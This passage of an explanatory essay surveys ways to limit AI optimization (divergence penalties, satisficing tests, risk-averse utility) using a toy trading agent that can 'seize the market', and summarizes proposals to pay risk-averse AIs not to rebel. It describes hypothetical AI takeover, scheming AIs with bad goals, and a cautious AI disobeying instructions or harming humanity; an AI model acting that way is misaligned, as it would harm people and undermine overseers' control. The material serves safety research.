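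Experiments also support the stricter measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, compared penalties in five environments with flawed rewards, and chi-squared often did better than KL. Developers usually penalize differences between the agent's choice of action in each situation and the base policy's, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Penalizing changes in how often the agent reaches each situation consistently worked better. In a task about controlling blood glucose, for example, this kind of penalty directly kept glucose levels close to those under the base policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which designers in the field would not have. Kwa and colleagues add that switching from actions to situations doesn't remove KL's weakness with heavy tails.

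Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where plain KL fails. In this class, the chance of a reward above t must fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ above zero. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, including the jackpots in the table above, because their tails are heavier. Zhang and colleagues also tested higher-order penalties on rewards with artificially heavy tails and on deliberate attacks against the reward model. In both tests, these penalties kept the trained model's reward closer to a more trustworthy one than KL did.

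### How hard to push

Even with a well-chosen measure, the designers must still decide how much departure to allow. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They first show that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless its reward function contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. They then consider an agent with a KL penalty for departing from a base of safe, uninformed policies. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of reward function and optimization strength makes this agent better than the base.

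The trading agent shows how small the improvement can be. Suppose each seizure does 5,000 of harm, and the agent tilts the base by e^(βU) as before. Profit minus harm starts at 4.796, rises to about 4.84 when β is 0.0022, and then falls. When β is large enough to bring expected profit up to 10, profit minus harm is −14.6. The law guarantees that a good setting exists for some reward function, but gives the designers no way to find that setting. Marklund and colleagues also assume that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, which excludes heavy tails in the real goal.

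Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *Embedded Agency* raises the same concern about quantilizers. Performance seems to improve as the designers turn up the setting, until the system fails, and the failure may be sudden. In the trading example, expected profit rises steadily with β on both sides of the turning point, so the designers could not find that point by watching profit. Its position depends on the omitted harm. If a seizure did 50,000 of harm instead of 5,000, even the slightest tilt towards profit would leave the designers worse off than copying the base, whereas the quantilizer with q = 0.48 would still score 9.9.

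## Would testing something other than the average work better?

A quantilizer works well only if its base distribution is good, and the designers may not have one they trust. They could instead keep the satisficer's pass-or-fail test and apply it to something other than the average.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets that all average about 4.5 but carry very different risks. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third has one chance in a million of winning 5,500,000 and otherwise loses 1. Someone who wants to avoid terrible outcomes will reject the second bet, and someone who ignores very unlikely outcomes will reject the third.

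Designers could choose from at least four replacement tests:

- **Range:** the average must lie between 10 and 15.
- **Success probability:** profit must reach 10 with probability at least 0.95.
- **Trimmed average:** the average must be at least 10 after the agent ignores extreme results that have a probability below ε at either end, here 0.1%.
- **Risk-averse utility:** the average of log(1 + U) must be at least log 11, the value of a certain profit of 10.

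| Policy | Range | Success probability | Trimmed average | Risk-averse utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Idle | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Long shot | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Half Long shot, half Idle | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 1% Seizure, 99% Idle | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Seizure | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
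| Seize-and-discard | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Seize-and-discard passes every test that Steady passes, because all four tests use only the probability of each profit, and that probability is the same for both policies.

### An upper limit on the average

In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong calls an agent that uses the range test a doubly bounded satisficer. He was looking for a design that wouldn't turn itself into a maximizer of its own utility function. An ordinary satisficer is allowed to do that, but the trading agent with a range isn't, because a profit maximizer would seize the market and average 1,000, which is outside the range.

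The agent could still become a maximizer of something else. Armstrong points out that if nothing is uncertain, the agent can meet its range by maximizing a function that equals 1 when utility lands in the range and 0 otherwise. This maximizer would have to choose a seizure, in this case Seize-and-discard, if Steady had even a tiny chance of falling short, just as an agent that maximizes its probability of reaching 10 would have to choose a seizure.

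Under uncertainty, a range can also permit behaviour with no obvious purpose. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent chooses between two randomly drawn payoffs. For some ranges, a good policy is to take the higher payoff if both are above a cutoff, and otherwise to choose at random. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is one half, this policy averages about 0.52, compared with 0.5 for always choosing at random and 0.67 for always taking the higher payoff. Armstrong finds no natural utility function that this policy maximizes.

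The range excludes Long shot only because its average of 20 is too high. Mixing Long shot with Idle lowers the average to 10, so the agent is allowed to take a gamble that is half as likely to pay off. Armstrong noted that the same trick works with an extreme policy such as Seizure.

The upper limit also penalizes the agent for getting better at ordinary trading. If Steady rose to 25, it would fail, and the agent would have to discard at least 10 of its profit or stay idle at least 40% of the time. Discarding profit also brings Seizure into the range, so Seize-and-discard, which was pointless under a plain threshold, becomes a natural way for a powerful agent to comply.

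Designers who want the agent to be free to do nothing might accept an average of 0 as well as anything from 10 to 15. Idle and Steady would then both pass, but a coin toss between them would average 6 and fail. Armstrong observes that gaps like the one between 0 and 10 give an agent another reason to avoid information, because a plan that depends on what the agent learns may have an average that falls in the gap.

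### The probability of success

Requiring at least a 95% chance that profit reaches 10, or P(U ≥ 10) ≥ 0.95, rules out Long shot, which succeeds 0.002% of the time. Diluting Long shot lowers that chance further. Like Yudkowsky's rule for painting the car, this requirement is still a threshold on expected utility, but for a utility function that equals 1 if profit reaches 10 and 0 otherwise.

The test also doesn't depend on how the designers value large profits. If a profit is worth its square root to them, they can require √U ≥ √10 with the same probability, and the same policies pass.

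For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The agent passes if it follows Steady with probability 95% and Ruin, which loses 1,000, with probability 5%, even though its average is −38.6. It would still pass if Ruin lost a billion.

Less obviously, the test can penalize an agent for spreading its risks. Suppose a trade passes the test by making 12 with probability 96% and otherwise losing 20. If the agent splits its money equally between two independent trades of this kind, both succeed only 92.2% of the time. When only one fails, the agent loses 4 overall, so the split fails the test. Yet the average is unchanged, and the chance of losing 20 has fallen from 4% to 0.16%.

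Brown and Sim (2009), in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions*, address this problem in finance. Following Simon, they judge an investment by its ability to reach a goal, either a fixed target or the performance of a competing benchmark. They argue that investors often find it much easier to state a target than a tolerance for risk. They show that satisficing measures correspond to measures of risk and propose a class that rewards diversification.

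Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, is a common measure of risk that rewards diversification. For the single trade above, the worst 5% of outcomes average −13.6, and for the split they average −4.5. Researchers have used this measure in training language models to reduce rare but harmful responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that takes the desired level of risk as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining it. If a trading agent's worst 5% of outcomes had to average at least 10, it could not include Ruin in 5% of its plan, but Seizure would pass because even its worst outcome is 1,000.

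### Medians

Lowering the required probability of success to one half turns the test into a threshold on median utility. In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong considers an agent that maximizes the median, partly because it would reject Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small payment in return for an enormous but extremely unlikely reward.

His own example shows the danger of maximizing the median outcome. Suppose each car journey without a seat belt carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, and someone will make 400,000 journeys. If they never wear a seat belt, they have about a 33% chance of dying. Since that is less than half, the median outcome is survival without the trivial inconvenience of buckling up, so the median maximizer never buckles up.

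Armstrong calls this ridiculous but says it happens only because the example considers seat belts in isolation. People also decide whether to smoke, whether to look before crossing the road and whether to walk near the edges of tall buildings. If the agent chooses one policy for all these risks, it takes enough precautions to keep its overall chance of death just below 50%. Including serious injuries, which are more common, makes it even more careful. More generally, the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and as independent choices accumulate, the standard deviation tends to shrink relative to the mean.

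For a single Long shot, the mean is 20 and the median is 0. For 50,000 independent Long shots, the chance of at least one win is 63%, and the median outcome is one win, which averages 20 per bet. A median satisficer would therefore reject a single Long shot but accept a large enough series of them.

That is sensible for ordinary, repeated bets, but a seizure of the market may happen only once. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a policy that could produce one pony, two ponies, or a universe converted into paperclips. Its median outcome is one pony. Similarly, the trading agent could follow Steady with probability 51% and Ruin otherwise, and its median profit would be 12.

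### Ignoring the extremes

The simplest way to ignore unlikely results is to give zero weight to every outcome whose probability is below some cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas call this fatally flawed, because it depends on how finely one divides outcomes. If ordinary trading could bring in thousands of slightly different profits, each with a probability below 0.1%, an agent with a 0.1% cutoff would ignore them all.

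They therefore define the cutoff by rank. A result is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below ε, and in the lower tail if the chance of doing at least that badly is below ε. The agent averages everything in between and uses the tails only to break ties. With ε = 0.1%, Long shot's jackpot is in the upper tail, so the bet is worth 0. The mixture of 1% Seizure and 99% Idle has a 1% chance of making 1,000, which is ten times ε, so it still averages 10 and passes.

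If the agent cuts exactly 0.1% of the probability from each end, even when this means counting only part of an outcome's probability, the mixture's average is 9/0.998 ≈ 9.02. The mixture now fails, but it passes again if the probability of a seizure rises to 1.1%. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because it excludes only the mixtures that seize the market least often. If the agent cuts 5% from each end, a mixture of Seizure and Idle still passes when it seizes the market at least 5.9% of the time.

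Because the test also drops the worst results, it ignores rare disasters. If Steady also carried a 0.09% chance of losing a billion, it would still pass with a trimmed average of 12, although its true average would be about −900,000. Armstrong, who proposed a similar agent, noted that the two ends need not use the same ε. If the designers drop only the best 0.1% of results, Long shot still fails, and so does the version of Steady with the possible disaster. The test then averages the worst 99.9% of outcomes, which is a mild version of conditional value at risk.

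Wherever the designers put the cutoff, a tiny change in probability can matter more than any change in the prize. With ε = 0.1%, a 0.101% chance of 10,000 passes the simple version of the test, while a 0.099% chance of a trillion fails. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no cutoff rules out all and only the objectionable long shots. If a bet just below the cutoff is objectionable, one just above it hardly seems better. Tarsney goes further in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) and argues that the intuition against giving up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one can't be defended as a fully general principle.

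Armstrong used an example about coupons to show that the right ε also depends on how an agent groups its decisions. Each coupon costs almost nothing and pays 1 with a small probability. An agent with ε = 0.1% can judge its whole plan in advance or build a subagent that judges each purchase separately.

| Offers | Judging the whole plan | Judging each purchase |
|---|---|---|
| One coupon with a 0.075% chance | Refuses, since 0.075% is below ε | Refuses |
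| Two coupons with a 0.075% chance each | Buys both, since the chance of a win is about 0.15% | Refuses both |
| A coin toss decides whether the agent can buy a coupon with a 0.15% chance | Refuses, since the overall chance is 0.075% | Buys if it gets the offer |

No single ε works for both the second and third cases, because to act as the original agent wants, the subagent needs an ε below 0.075% in the second case and above 0.15% in the third.

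The agent's choice can also depend on offers it never receives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent can buy a coupon with a 0.075% chance of paying 1 or one with a 0.15% chance of paying 2. If it plans to buy whichever it is offered, its overall chance of winning is 0.1125%, which is above ε, so it buys. If the second coupon's chance of paying were 0.105%, the overall chance would be 0.09%, which is below ε, and the agent would buy neither. Whether it buys the first coupon therefore depends on the second coupon's odds, even after the coin toss has ruled the second coupon out.

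The same thing happens with Long shot if the agent can take the bet every day. Over 50 days, the chance of winning at least once is just below 0.1%, so the agent ignores it. Over 51 days, the chance is just above 0.1%, so the jackpot counts in full and the plan passes with an average of about 20 a day. Designers who chose ε = 0.1% to exclude Long shot would also have to decide how long a plan the agent may consider.

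### A utility function that dislikes risk

Designers can keep the average but apply it to a concave utility function, one that rises more slowly as profit grows. With log(1 + U), Steady is worth 2.56, above the bar of log 11 ≈ 2.40. Long shot is worth log(1,000,001)/50,000, or about 0.0003. Seizure is worth 6.91, so a mixture of Seizure and Idle passes only if the probability of a seizure is at least 2.40/6.91, or about 35%.

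The 1% mixture no longer passes, but Seizure by itself still passes comfortably, and any mixture of Seizure and Idle that passes causes grave harm at least 35% of the time. If the agent chose the probability of a seizure uniformly from the acceptable range, it would seize the market 67% of the time on average, up from 50.5% under the original threshold.

The logarithm also isn't defined for losses of 1 or more, so it can't be used to evaluate Ruin. And it has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can make any long shot pass. For Long shot to pass, the prize would have to be 11⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1, a number with more than 52,000 digits.

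One function that has a limit is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is profit or wealth and α sets the strength of the aversion to risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With α = 0.01, a certain profit of 10 is worth about 0.095. A 1 in 50,000 chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most 0.00002, so no version of Long shot can pass. Ruin could make up at most about 1 in 1.2 million of a mixture with Steady, compared with 0.2% under the original threshold.

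CARA also removes much of the trouble with grouping. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent finds as good as the gamble. For a CARA agent, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. If each day's trading is worth at least 10 to the agent and the days are independent, a plan is worth at least 10 a day, whether it covers 50 days or 51.

The gambles have to be independent, however. Suppose a CARA agent will receive 1,000 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An extra 100 is then worth about 22,000 times as much to it on tails as on heads. Beckstead and Thomas object to a similar feature of every theory that avoids recklessness without giving up transitivity. Under any such theory, good things elsewhere that the agent can't affect can radically change which of its options is best.

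### Paying risk-averse AIs to cooperate

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for training AI systems to approximate constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Their AI maximizes expected utility rather than satisficing, but it is risk-averse about its own resources. If it turns out to have bad goals, people can pay it not to rebel.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it were risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Now suppose that it is a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar, and that it sees only a 51% chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars. It cooperates if

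0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought puts the offer at $394, equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. It recommends paying far more, partly to allow for errors in judging the AI's attitude to risk and partly because AIs may deserve fair pay.

The AI doesn't have to be this cautious. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the required offer rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for very capable work. Too much caution is also a problem, because an AI that cared almost entirely about certainty would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

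However much people offer, a deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. The trading agent's Seizure is certain to succeed, so no payment could exceed its utility by more than a trivial amount, and the agent would reject an offer if it had any real doubt about being paid. If Seizure had only a 50% chance of success and brought in nothing if it failed, a certain payment of 70 would be enough. Forethought accepts that its argument fails for AIs that are nearly sure of winning. It hopes to make deals with earlier, less powerful systems and pay them to reveal bad goals or help with safety research.

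A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AIs risk-averse would remove warning shots, because AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of its bad goals in exchange for payment, without the damage of a failed rebellion. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *risk averse ais* doubted that people would take such evidence as seriously as an actual attempt. The commenter also worried that training might make a scheming AI cautious about everything, including deals.

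Strong risk aversion can also make an AI refuse useful work. In Forethought's example, an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same attitude to human welfare might disobey an instruction that carried a tiny risk of catastrophe, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Paying the AI helps if it could use the payment to soften a catastrophe, but Forethought admits this doesn't fully solve the problem. It advises companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

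A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *risk averse ais* thread also objected that it is strange to expect developers to be able to reliably make a superintelligence risk-averse about paperclips but not to stop it from wanting to fill the universe with them. Forethought answers that risk aversion is an easier target. Developers can calculate the correct choice between two gambles exactly, whereas they may struggle to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. Many degrees of risk aversion would also be good enough. These are good reasons to expect that developers can train an AI accurately on small gambles, but they can't safely train it on a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to hope that its caution on small gambles carries over to that one.

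### What training has achieved

Early experiments give that hope some support. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four language models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their instructions. The target was CARA with α = 0.01, under which a coin toss between $100 and nothing is worth about $38. The main test presented a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The models never saw this format during training, but they did about as well on the test as models trained directly on that format.

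The results varied more when the researchers changed the format, for example by placing the decision within a larger task or replacing numbers with words such as "likely". The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for the alternatives. On the two Gemma models, the alternatives did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In all four models, training unintentionally increased the preference for immediate rewards.

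Dhoot and colleagues also report earlier work in which training on small gambles partly carried over to much larger ones. These tests used hypothetical stakes, so they are weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power.

Models without this training are much less cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%, while two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. At a 15% premium, a model values a gamble averaging $10 million at $8.5 million. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would value a coin toss between $20 million and nothing, which has the same average, at about $69.
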